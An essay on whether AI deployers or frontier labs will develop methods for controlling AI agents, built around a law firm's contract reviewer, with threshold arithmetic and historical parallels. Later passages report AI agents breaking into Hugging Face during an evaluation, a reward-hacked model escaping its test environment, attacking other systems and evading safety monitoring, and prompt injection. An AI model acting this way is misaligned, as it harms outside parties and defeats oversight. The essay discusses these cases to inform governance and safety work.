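# Who will develop AI control methods: deployers in their own industries or frontier labs

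## What the dispute is about and who is involved

People use AI control methods to keep an AI system within set bounds, or to notice, stop and undo what it does outside them. These methods include monitoring, permissions, approval steps, testing, logs and fail-safes. People who study AI governance disagree about who will develop most of them. Some expect it to be the organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and law firms, because they think good oversight depends on local knowledge. Others expect it to be the companies that train the models, or the software vendors, standards bodies and auditors in between. The question is hard to answer in general, partly because a single AI system usually has limits set by several of these parties at once.

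### Six limits on one contract reviewer

A law firm might use an AI agent to review contracts. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as opening files and drafting text, with little human direction. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026), written for Harvey, a company that sells legal AI to law firms, describes a typical instruction to look through the buyer's representations (its formal assurances) in a purchase agreement and flag anything unusual. To do that, the agent might pull 50 documents from the firm's files. At least six things limit the agent before a finished markup leaves the firm.

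The company that makes the model sets the first limits before the firm buys anything, by training the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on European law, argues that some limits work best at this level. It says that keeping an agent from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable when done in the model than through overlapping safeguards that every downstream developer must build. Other companies can train the model further. The Law Institute of Victoria's *Generative AI in the Law Snapshot* (2026) describes Harvey's tools as a version of ChatGPT trained further on case law and statute, and then on the client firm's own work.

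The model's maker can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, but it designs these filters for dangers that all its customers share, such as malicious code. Such a filter would let through a paragraph that discloses one client's price ceiling to the other side's lawyers, because nothing in the wording shows that the ceiling is secret. A vendor could add a second filter, but it would need the firm's records to catch the disclosure.

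The harness is the code, prompts, tools and permissions that turn a model into a working system. Pereyra wants the harness to tie each run of the agent to one client matter, so that the agent cannot open anything outside that matter or carry anything over from an earlier one. If the software cannot confirm that a document belongs, it should skip the document and flag the doubt. Older document systems often grant access in doubtful cases and log it for later. This is a vendor's account of good design, and it comes with no test results. Harvey writes the harness here, but the model's maker or a firm with enough engineers could also write one. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, offers its own contract reviewer, *Legal*, which goes through an agreement clause by clause and marks each one green, yellow or red.

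The firm's permissions build on an older practice called "ethical walls", procedures that stop confidential information passing between lawyers whose clients have opposed interests. A court can disqualify a whole firm when a wall fails. Professional rules impose the duty, the firm decides where to put each wall, and separate companies sell the software that checks for conflicts and restricts access to files. Pereyra thinks it is a mistake for an AI vendor to build a parallel conflicts system, and that the agent should inherit the firm's existing walls.

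Then a lawyer reads the markup and accepts or rejects it. Anthropic tells customers on its product page that licensed attorneys should review all outputs. The firm and the profession could have designed this step without a technology company, since partners have always checked associates' work. But Pereyra estimates that a junior associate reviews 30 to 50 documents a day, while an agent gets through hundreds in minutes, and the supervising lawyer sees only the result. If the agent opened a file behind an ethical wall, reviewing the markup comes too late to prevent the breach.

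The last limit is the audit log, which Harvey (2026), in announcing new settings for administrators, describes as a timestamped record of approvals, denials, permission changes and guest activity in shared workspaces. The vendor's engineers wrote it, but courts influence what such a log has to contain, because a firm that relies on an ethical wall must show who it screened, when, and how. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) states more generally that records support oversight only if they show who controlled each part of a workflow, what evidence was available, and when someone could have intervened.

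### Labs, vendors and deployers

A **frontier lab** is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An **application vendor**, such as Harvey or Mixus, builds and sells a product for an industry on top of a lab's model. Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026) describes Mixus agents that take tasks by email and return edited contracts, with approval workflows that operate across the firm. A **deployer** is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, in this case the law firm.

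Writers use these words differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls whoever adapts a model for a specific use the "deployer", which would make Harvey the deployer and the law firm a user. The EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions. The paper's point that no single party sees the whole system holds whichever labels are used. Users know best what they will do with the tool but may not know about failure modes that arise earlier in the supply chain.

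The roles also overlap within companies. Anthropic is a lab, but its contract reviewer also makes it an application vendor. Its Italian-language page for lawyers, *Claude per il settore legale*, lists the vendor Harvey among the services that customers can connect to Claude, so they can use a vendor's product within the lab's.

A lab is also a deployer when its staff use its own agents. Anthropic's guide for law firms, *Claude for the legal industry*, describes how the company's in-house lawyers use Claude to compare contract versions and recommend fallback wording from the team's playbook (its written negotiating positions). A lawyer reviews the work before it goes further. Law firms use the tool in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more telling case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw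 failures that its pre-release tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before it restored limited access.

Whether a lab or a deployer gets credit for those safeguards depends on whether safeguards are counted by company or by role. The episode supports the main reason for the deployer view, that people learn what to control by using a system, but it does not support the prediction that hospitals and banks will be the ones to learn it.

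### The families of control method

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, has the broadest catalogue of AI control methods. It is also the starting point of the argument that deployers will do most of the work of developing them. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside two extremes, trusting the model's training entirely and having a person approve every action, and describe the methods in between.

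*Auditing* means assessing how well a system does what it should, either before use or at intervals. A law firm could audit the contract agent by running it on old deals whose problems its lawyers already know. *Monitoring* means watching the system while it works and calling in a person when it behaves unexpectedly. *Least privilege*, a principle from computer security, means giving each program access only to what its task requires, as in limiting the contract agent to one client matter.

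An *approval step* makes the system wait until a person accepts an action. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of requiring approval for every action because, they argue, this removes most of the gain from automation, so the reviewer either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor who has dropped the check. A firm might therefore set an escalation threshold, an estimated chance of error above which a clause goes to a lawyer.

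*Fail-safes* return a system to a safe state when something goes wrong. For example, an agent might skip a document it cannot classify. A *circuit breaker* halts operations when some measure passes a limit. Regulators introduced new ones for stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. A firm could use one to stop any agent that tries to open more than a handful of restricted files in an hour. *Reversible actions* are ones that people can undo, such as tracked changes in a draft. An email to opposing counsel cannot be undone, which is a good reason to require approval just before it is sent.

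Nearly all of these control methods came from system safety, computer security and human-computer interaction research, not from AI labs or the hospitals and law firms now buying agents. That complicates any claim about who "will develop" them, since much of the development is adapting an old idea to a new kind of system.

### Oversight, control and a narrower kind of control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that regulators use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They define control as operational measures, applied before or during the system's work, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid future ones. They call the two together "supervision". By these definitions, the matter boundary and the lawyer's approval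 of a markup are control, and reading the log later is oversight. Testers who attack a system before release are also doing oversight, but their findings prevent failures only once someone turns them into a control.

According to Manheim and Homewood, control without a person in the loop is sufficient only where someone can spell out in advance what the system may and may not do, and oversight requires a person able to recognise a failure. The contract agent needs both. Software can enforce the rule "open only files from this matter", but no one has a complete definition of an "unusual" representation, so a lawyer who has read many representations has to identify the unusual ones. People arguing over who will develop control methods generally use "control" to mean both control and oversight, which covers everything in the catalogue above.

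Some AI safety researchers use "control" more narrowly, for safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against them. Manheim and Homewood's definition includes only part of that work, and also covers simpler systems and more ordinary failures. This matters for the dispute because evidence about one sense may not apply well to the other. A law firm that writes excellent approval rules has shown it can catch mistakes, but it may not know how to catch a model that is hiding something.

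### Inventing, configuring and operating

"Deployers will develop the control methods" can mean that they will *invent* them, creating methods that did not exist before. It can mean that they will *configure* them, setting an existing method for their own use, or that they will *operate* them from day to day. For the contract reviewer a rough allocation looks like this:

| Limit | Who invented it | Who configures it | Who operates it |
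|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Labs | Lab, sometimes the vendor | Lab |
| Input and output filters | Labs, drawing on older security software | Lab | Lab |
| Matter boundary in the harness | Vendor, adapting the ethical wall | Vendor, from the firm's records | Vendor's software |
| Access permissions | Law firms and makers of conflicts software | Firm | Firm |
| Lawyer's review | Legal profession | Firm | Individual lawyer |
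| Audit log | Computer security, well before AI | Vendor and firm | Firm's administrators |

A deployer can operate, configure or invent a control method without doing the other two. A small firm that installs a vendor's product with its default settings and has its lawyers approve the markups operates a control method it neither configured nor invented. In Anthropic's contract reviewer, the customer sets standard positions, acceptable ranges and the triggers that send a clause to a person, so the customer configures a mechanism that the lab wrote. The customer might not run it, because Anthropic also offers to host agents for its clients and handle their permissions and audit trail. Law firms worked out the ethical wall, but a vendor may end up both configuring and running the version that restricts the agent. The inventor can also come from outside the industry. Elliot Katz, a co-founder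 of Mixus, previously ran a company that kept humans in the loop for self-driving vehicles, and he brought the principle to law.

The hardest distinction to draw is between configuring an AI system and inventing a method of controlling it. Anthropic's guide describes a privacy lawyer who turns a workflow she has been running by hand into a reusable instruction file containing her firm's template and approval steps. A sensible test is whether another organisation could copy from the file a method it lacked, or would find only the firm's own answers in a standard form. If every such file counts as an invention, it is easy to show that deployers develop control methods, but showing it means little.

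The question of who will develop control methods often gets mixed up with the questions of who should have final authority over an agent's actions and who is responsible for AI risks. On authority, Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that labs should constrain what models can do, while the organisation that bears the consequences, such as a bank or law firm, should decide whether a particular action goes ahead. Wang works for a company and argues for a particular design of approval records, but the distinction is useful because a firm can hold final authority through tools that someone else invented. On responsibility, the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of 24 AI risks. Their ratings concern who can and should address those risks,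 not who will develop any given method.

Testing the claim about invention would mean listing the distinct methods in actual use and tracing each one to the organisation that first made it work. The count would lean towards labs, because they publish papers, while methods described only in a law firm's internal memos would be missed. Whoever did the count would also need a rule for adaptations such as the matter boundary, and would have to decide whether a filter that runs on every request to a model should count as much as a check in one hospital department.

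Vendors have most of the evidence on configuring. They could report what share of customers change the default thresholds and playbooks, and whether those changes affect what the system does. If most customers keep the defaults, the claim fails, however many settings the product offers.

Measuring who operates a control requires records of who approves, stops or reverses the agent's actions, how long they spend on each decision, and how often they disagree with the agent. A lawyer who accepts all of the agent's markups within seconds may be approving them in name only, or the markups may be good enough to accept that quickly. To find out, a second lawyer would have to review a sample of them.

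## The case that deployers will build the methods

The case for deployers draws heavily on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to arrive over decades, as organisations build products on it and rearrange their work around it, and they expect people to learn to control AI during that change. Their argument strongly supports the claim that deployers will configure and operate control methods, but gives less support to the claim that deployers will invent most of them, a claim they do not make.

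### From slow adoption to control jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as a new kind of language model, from applications, the products that businesses can use. New methods can appear quickly, but applications take longer where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers have to learn from real use and can expand that use only as fast as safety allows. This process took more than two decades for self-driving cars. Organisations also keep much of their knowledge in people's heads, and privacy concerns may stop them from sharing what they have written down. So developers have to learn separately in each industry and, for complex tasks, perhaps in each organisation.

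Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep growing, and they would rather limit what AI systems have the power to do than rely on training models to behave well. They doubt that training is enough, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model lacks. Someone who asks for a persuasive email might be a marketer or might be planning a phishing attack, and the email could be the same in both cases. The best defences against phishing are therefore downstream of the model, in email scanners, browsers and staff training. A developer could give the model more context about the user, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the principle of least privilege and creates more private data for attackers to steal.

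This reasoning is about deliberate misuse, but much of it also applies to honest mistakes, such as when an AI contract reviewer discloses a client's price ceiling because only the law firm knows it is secret.

Auditing, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes all lie between trusting the model and approving its every action, so someone has to choose among them and combine them for each task. If the two extremes were the only choices, deployers would have little to design, because the lab would do the work in the first case and the firm would only need enough reviewers in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of methods also includes backup systems for critical parts and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

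Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Something similar happened in factories, where manual work gave way to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and responding when equipment fails. They also quote Karen Levy, who has studied truck drivers, on how much of the job is inspecting the vehicle, protecting the cargo and dealing with customers. Those tasks are harder to automate than highway driving. In slides for the World Bank on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will be about specification and control, and argues that people in a field know much more than AI experts about what AI can and cannot do in their work.

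More control jobs would be good evidence about who operates control methods, but weaker evidence about who develops them, because a worker who monitors an assembly line may only have learned to respond to alarms that came with the equipment. Such jobs would also put more people in a position to notice what existing methods miss, which could lead some of them to invent new ones.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of the change, with regulation filling gaps, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is self-driving cars, where they think safety caused much of the difference in commercial success. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

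This evidence for deployers is weaker than it first appears, because the comparison includes only a few companies and Waymo both develops its driving system and runs the cars. Such a company bears the consequences of the system's failures and can also change the system. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool may bear the consequences of the tool's failures without being able to change much about it. The hospital could profit from demanding better control while someone else profits from producing it.

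Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a case in which the market did not work. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and competition has arguably pushed them to make their feeds more engaging with too little attention to safety. People can usually trace the harm from a car crash to the product, but the cause is much harder to establish when a feed harms someone. Industries now adopting AI agents differ in the same way. A bank whose agent sends money to the wrong account will probably find out within days. A law firm whose contract reviewer misses a clause might find out years later, in litigation, or never. Market pressure should produce better control in the bank than in the law firm, even if both care equally about getting things right.

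### The electric utility and the factory

Narayanan took the point about organisations further in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. The transcript, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), appears in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he runs with Kapoor. His example was factory electrification. In steam-powered factories, one large engine drove the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left everything else in place, which did not work well. The gains came after about 40 years, when they rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

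Narayanan expects AI to require the same kind of reorganisation, and says in the keynote that this is "not just a job for the AI companies", much as redesigning factories was not the electric utility's job. His wording still leaves the labs a share of the work. He also expects some barriers to remain even with better models, including regulation, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, and unwritten professional knowledge.

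The keynote also covers evaluation, which bears on control. Language models are general-purpose, so people need to test each improvement in law, journalism and every other field where they want to use the models. A test that works for legal research is little help in judging whether a model can check facts for a newspaper. Narayanan thinks this work is hard to automate and does not scale, and that people's effort will shift from building AI systems to evaluating them. His team tries to measure qualities that accuracy scores leave out, such as whether an agent gives consistent results.

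The case that deployers will build control methods is probably strongest for evaluation. A law firm's lawyers have to say what counts as a good answer, and the firm has old cases to test against. However, Narayanan also describes a new community of specialists in evaluating agents, which has its own best practices and is starting to separate from the people who build agents. Some of these specialists work at universities, and deployers might well hire others. If the specialists design the test procedures and the firm's lawyers supply the cases and grade the answers, the firm does essential work but doesn't invent the procedures.

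The comparison with electricity has limits, too. Electric utilities sold the same current to everyone and had little reason to learn how a factory worked. Labs sell tools for particular jobs, such as coding agents and contract reviewers, and some send staff to their customers. A September 2025 guide to the essay AI as Normal Technology describes OpenAI engineers working with the farm machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised pesticide advice. If a utility's engineers had spent months on the factory floor, they might have worked out a few of the new layouts. Factory owners also didn't develop electrical safety rules by themselves. Electrical, insurance and architectural bodies in the United States agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897, well before most factories had reorganised.

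Narayanan speculates that if coding agents become able to write large programs without serious bugs, it might make more sense for each organisation to have its own software than for millions of people to share one product. Software development could then move from software companies to the companies that use the software. This would help the deployer view considerably. A law firm, for example, would write its own harness, including the permissions and approval steps, and would have many more chances to invent control methods. Narayanan presents this as a guess about a stage of adoption that has not started, even in software engineering.

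### How far Narayanan and Kapoor go

Narayanan and Kapoor predict "increasing innovation to find new models for human control" but don't say who will do the innovating, so citing them for the claim that deployers will invent most control methods extends their argument. They credit older engineering fields with most existing methods, and technical AI safety research with "many new ideas". These include using a language model to judge whether an action that another model proposes is safe, teaching a system to pass uncertain decisions to a person, designing agents whose activity people can easily see, and having a simpler, more reliable system oversee a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this research as a source of ideas that developers, deployers and operators can all use to reduce accidents.

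They give developers and deployers joint primary responsibility, but come closer to the deployer view on who should exercise control. They rank the parties from most to least centralised: governments, model developers, application developers, deployers and end users. Under resilience, the approach they prefer, control usually happens at the lowest possible level. They also warn that rules can burden model developers with risks in particular workplaces that those developers cannot foresee. This is a view about who should configure and operate controls, and a hospital could do both using a method from a lab.

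Their earlier writing has a similar limit. In March 2024, AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* argued that people cannot judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how someone will use it. This is not a general argument for leaving safety to deployers, because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and said that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also recommended that companies hosting a model monitor how customers use it, since a host can more easily spot a suspicious pattern across hundreds of requests from one account than judge each request as it arrives. A deployer is poorly placed to use this control method because it sees only its own requests. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, sensibly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or workplace, and that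 blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since become less confident that control is easy. Their September 2025 guide said that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard and required no scientific breakthroughs. A year later, after hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem". They still think known methods would have prevented that incident, but they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

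The second admission matters for the deployer view because no hospital or bank is using a model before its release, so only the lab can supply the controls at that stage. The remedies they propose also suggest a wider division of labour than the original essay did. They want research into better methods, easy-to-use tools built from existing methods, and changes within organisations so that people use the tools. Most deployers could take part in the organisational changes, but far fewer have staff who could do the research or build the tools.

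Even deployers that know their own risks well are limited by money and skill. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies lack adequate defences, and that improving them is "not automatic". The essay is about defending against AI-assisted attacks from outside, not a hospital's control of its own AI, but a hospital without the staff to secure its network is unlikely to have spare engineers to invent ways to supervise agents.

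A separate essay on risk management for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop models, and that deployers should assess the risks of their particular uses. But it also argues that developers and deployers together are not enough. It cites research by the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that the routines that make companies efficient can filter out the information about risk that regulators want them to notice. Deployers' local knowledge can therefore include blind spots. For example, a hospital department that has always ignored a certain kind of alert may design its AI oversight so that people keep ignoring it.

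### The arithmetic of local knowledge

A stronger argument for the deployer view is that deployers have the numbers that determine whether a control method works well in a particular setting. This argument does not depend on predictions about adoption.

Suppose a deployer can pay someone to check an AI system's output before acting on it. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *L* the loss if the deployer acts on a wrong output, and *C* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check that always catches errors, the deployer pays only *C*. The deployer should therefore pay for the check when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

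If a $10 review always catches the error, it is worth doing when the chance of an error is above 2% for errors that cost $500, or above 0.02% for errors that cost $50,000. Two firms could therefore use the same model on similar documents, and one should check cases that are a hundred times less likely to be wrong. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, each check saves half as much on average and the thresholds double to 4% and 0.04%. The lab that trained the model doesn't know the review cost, the error cost or the catch rate unless the firm shares them.

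A similar problem affects monitors. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of wrong outputs (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of correct ones (its specificity). If 10% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the monitor flags 900 of those 1,000. It also flags 5% of the 9,000 correct outputs, which is 450 false alarms. So 900 of the 1,350 alerts, or 67%, are correct.

If errors are rarer, at 1% of cases, only 100 outputs are wrong, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so only 90 of its 585 alerts, or 15%, are right. The monitor has not changed, but most of its alerts are now false. Reviewers tend to stop paying attention when that happens, as doctors have with alerts from a sepsis prediction tool.

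The two calculations fit together. With a 1% error rate, the monitor sorts the cases into two groups, and each firm can compare the chance of error in each group with its own threshold:

| Group | Cases | Errors | Chance of error | If an error costs $500 (threshold 2%) | If an error costs $50,000 (threshold 0.02%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 585 | 90 | 15.4% | Review | Review |
| Not flagged | 9,415 | 10 | 0.11% | Accept | Review |

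With the monitor, the first firm pays $5,850 for 585 reviews and avoids 90 errors that would have cost it $45,000. It accepts the other 9,415 outputs without review, because reviewing them would cost $94,150 and avoid only ten errors worth $5,000. The second firm should still review every case, since the ten errors the monitor misses would cost it $500,000, but the monitor can help it decide which cases to review first. A single policy for both firms would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

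All of this supports local configuration, but purely local control has a weakness, because a firm has to know *p* as well as *L* and *C*. If a firm tests a system on *n* cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that errors are rarer than 2% therefore takes about 150 error-free cases, and showing that they are rarer than 0.02% takes about 15,000. A small law firm does not have 15,000 old contracts whose problems its lawyers have already identified. The firms with the most expensive errors need the most evidence, and they may be able to get it only by pooling results through a vendor or a trade body. Pooling helps only if the firms' cases are similar, so differences between firms limit how much evidence they can share.

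The arithmetic also does not show that deployers must invent anything. The threshold rule is the same formula everywhere, and the alert calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem. A vendor could write software with fields for the cost of a review, the loss from an error and the local error rate, and the deployer would only have to fill them in.

The history of the threshold rule is also mixed. In 1970 C. K. Chow, a researcher at the computer maker IBM, published a rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide so that a person could handle the case. In 1980 two practising physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, on when a doctor should treat, test or do neither. The ideas are closely related though they came from different problems, and neither Chow nor the physicians needed the other's local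 knowledge to write down the formula.

### When users invent

The arithmetic doesn't show whether organisations that know their own problems also tend to invent the solutions. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, calls a firm a *user* of an invention if it expects to benefit by using it, and a *manufacturer* if it expects to benefit by selling it. In *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), he traced innovations in several fields to whoever first developed them. A similar count for AI control methods would help settle who develops them. Users had developed 77% of the innovations he studied in scientific instruments and 67% of those in equipment for making semiconductors and circuit boards. Manufacturers had developed 94% of the innovations in tractor shovels and 90% of those in engineering plastics.

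So there is no general rule about whether users or manufacturers invent. Von Hippel's explanation was that whoever expected to gain the most usually did the work. A scientist who needs a measurement that no existing instrument can make has a strong reason to build one, while a construction company may gain little from a slightly better shovel that its competitors can also buy.

His later work gives a second reason, which is close to the argument from local knowledge. His 1994 article on "sticky information" points out that some information is hard to move in a form that the recipient can use. A nurse may know that a certain ward always runs late on Fridays and why this matters, but writing down all such details for an engineer would take longer than the engineer's whole project. People tend to solve a problem where the sticky information it requires is located. When that information is split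 between two places, they pass the problem back and forth, or divide it so that each side works on the part it understands.

The knowledge needed for AI control is often split between the deployer and the lab. The hospital or law firm knows what a harmful error looks like, and the lab knows how its models were trained and how they tend to fail. Von Hippel's example of a divided problem was the custom computer chip. Chip makers kept the difficult knowledge of fabrication and gave customers design tools, which the customers used to arrange the circuits for their own products. Anthropic's contract reviewer divides the work in much the same way, since the lab wrote the mechanism and the law firm supplies its own negotiating positions. On this account, we should expect many deployers to design their own settings with tools that someone else made.

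Some deployers would go further and change the tools. In a 2003 article, Nikolaus Franke and von Hippel studied the security features of Apache, a free program for running websites. They found that needs differed a great deal between websites. About 19% of the users surveyed had modified the software for their own purposes, and they were more satisfied with it than the users who had not. This is the most relevant of von Hippel's cases for AI, because security features are a control method. But Apache users could read and change the whole program, while a firm that uses a closed model can change only the harness around it, which limits what it could invent. Also, although 19% is a large share, a modification that suits one website is often closer to configuration than to a new method.

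Information can also become less sticky, meaning easier to transfer. Labs can acquire local knowledge by placing engineers in a customer's offices, and an agent that reads the firm's old files and asks its staff questions might do this more cheaply. If that works, the main reason to expect deployers to invent the methods would weaken, even if their needs stayed the same.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg give a different economic argument for invention outside the labs. In *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), they described technologies, such as the semiconductor, that spread to many industries, keep improving and make innovation more worthwhile in the industries that use them. They called this last property "innovational complementarity". Electric motors, for example, reduced energy costs and also let people design better factories. A better AI model would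 similarly raise the return on inventing a good way to supervise it in a bank, and that invention would raise the return on improving the model.

The theory supports deployers less clearly than that example suggests. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's "application sectors" include companies that build products with the technology, such as a manufacturer that puts chips in its machines. In AI these would often be application vendors. A vendor that sells legal AI is part of an application sector in their sense and a manufacturer in von Hippel's, so under either theory vendors could well invent the controls.

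Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also predicted too little innovation on both sides, because neither side captures the full benefit of its own work. A hospital that spends a year developing a new way to supervise an AI agent bears the whole cost, while other hospitals can copy the result. It has more reason to set its own thresholds, because that work benefits its own wards whatever other hospitals do. Most deployers therefore have more incentive to configure existing methods than to build new ones. The most likely exceptions are deployers large enough to recover the cost by themselves, or so badly served by existing methods that they cannot wait.

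### Where three safety methods came from

Other industries have already had to find ways to control complex and dangerous technology. Three well-known cases show the circumstances in which users invented safety methods, but not how often this happens.

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is the best example supporting the deployer view. In 1963, engineers at ICI, a British chemical company, were designing a plant to make phenol. A small team went through the plans line by line, adapting a questioning technique that efficiency experts had used to study how people worked. The later form of the method applies guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to each part of the plant. For a pipe, "no flow" prompts the team to ask what could stop the flow, what would happen next and how the operators would notice. ICI engineer H. G. Lawley described the method in print in 1974.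 The Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977, and an international standard followed in 2001.

ICI made its money by running chemical plants, so it was a user in von Hippel's sense, and its engineers knew things about the process that an outside supplier would have struggled to learn. But ICI also designed its own plants, employed many engineers, and could change a pipe if the study found a problem. Few hospitals are in this position with an AI agent. A large bank that writes its own harness is closer, and so is a lab whose staff use its own agents.

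The thousands of companies that later adopted HAZOP did not have to reinvent it. They used its guide words to apply what they knew about their own plants. Deployers could likewise invent most control methods even if the typical deployer invents none, because one company like ICI is enough for a whole industry. The deployer view therefore depends on whether a few deployers in each industry have the engineers and the motive to develop methods, and whether they publish what they find.

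**Crew resource management**, which trains pilots to share information and challenge each other's decisions, has a more mixed origin. In December 1978, a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the crew dealt with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. NASA researchers who had been studying accidents found that many involved failures of communication, leadership and decision-making rather than flying skill, and they held a workshop with the airlines in 1979. United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981, with help from consultants who had developed training for business managers.

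United could not easily have found the pattern alone, because no airline has enough accidents of its own to study. NASA could study accidents across the industry, much as pooled test cases would reveal error rates that a single firm could not measure. The consultants supplied a format for the training, and the airline made it work with its own crews. Some pilots dismissed the early courses as "charm school", and later versions dealt more directly with the cockpit. The result required a deployer, but also a public research agency and an outside supplier. No aircraft manufacturer led the work, which makes sense because the problem was how people behaved around the machine.

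Volvo's three-point seat belt is evidence against the deployer view. In 1958 Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on aircraft ejection seats at Saab, and it introduced his belt the following year. There were earlier belts, including an American three-point design, but Bohlin's held both the chest and the hips with a single strap that the driver could fasten with one hand. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent.

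A driver has no special knowledge of what happens to a body in a crash, and the physics is the same on every road. Volvo could therefore invent the seat belt, test it once, and put it in every car. Drivers had to wear it, but had little to adjust beyond the length of the strap. Many did not wear it until governments required it, beginning with the Australian state of Victoria in 1970.

Prompt injection is one AI hazard that resembles the crash. Someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and an agent follows them as if they came from its user. A law firm can reduce the damage by restricting which files the agent can open and requiring approval before it sends an email. But its lawyers understand no better than a hospital's doctors why the model obeys the hidden text, and the same attack may work at both organizations. If a lab learns to train the model to resist the attack, every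 deployer that uses the model gets the protection at once.

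## The case that frontier labs will build them

The case for labs is that many important control methods, such as training a model to resist prompt injection, are available only to the lab that trains the model. Labs can change and inspect a model in ways their customers cannot, they can spread the cost of a fix across all those customers, and they run new agents before anyone else does. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents with agents under test. These incidents are good evidence that labs meet new control problems first and devise many of the responses, but equally good evidence that labs don't always use the methods they already have.

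### Why labs are well placed

A model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers its developer adjusts during training, and customers of a closed model cannot change them. If such a model learns to cheat, a law firm using it can restrict what it can access, but only the lab can train it to stop.

Anthropic has some of the clearest evidence that flaws in training can make a model behave dangerously. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring their attempts at tasks in artificial environments. Some environments have flaws that let a model score well without doing the task, and exploiting them is called reward hacking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with such flaws. In tests where another language model simulated the computer systems, the resulting model broke out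 of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, behaved much less badly. Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and it does not think reward hacking is the only cause of such behaviour. But a hospital that deploys a model never sees its training environments, so it cannot repair them.

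Labs can also see more of what a model does than their customers can. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A lab can have a second model check that text for signs of trouble, while customers often get only a summary. A lab can also use probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Open-weight models are an exception. Their developers publish the weights, so a bank with enough engineers could run one, read all of its reasoning and internal activity, and retrain it. However, retraining on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

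A fix in the model reaches every customer, so a lab can recover the cost of a fix that no single customer would pay for. Suppose a fix costs $2 million and would save each of 1,000 customers $20,000. Together they would save $20 million, and the lab would break even if it collected a tenth of that, through higher prices or by keeping customers it would otherwise lose. But a lab's mistakes also reach every customer. An update that weakens a safeguard would weaken it for all 1,000 on the same day, possibly without any of them knowing.

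Labs are also more likely to see rare failures. Suppose an agent makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 100,000 tasks. A firm that gives it 5,000 tasks a year has about a 5% chance of seeing the mistake that year. If 200 such firms use the same model, the mistake happens about ten times a year, and a lab that could see all their records could study those cases.

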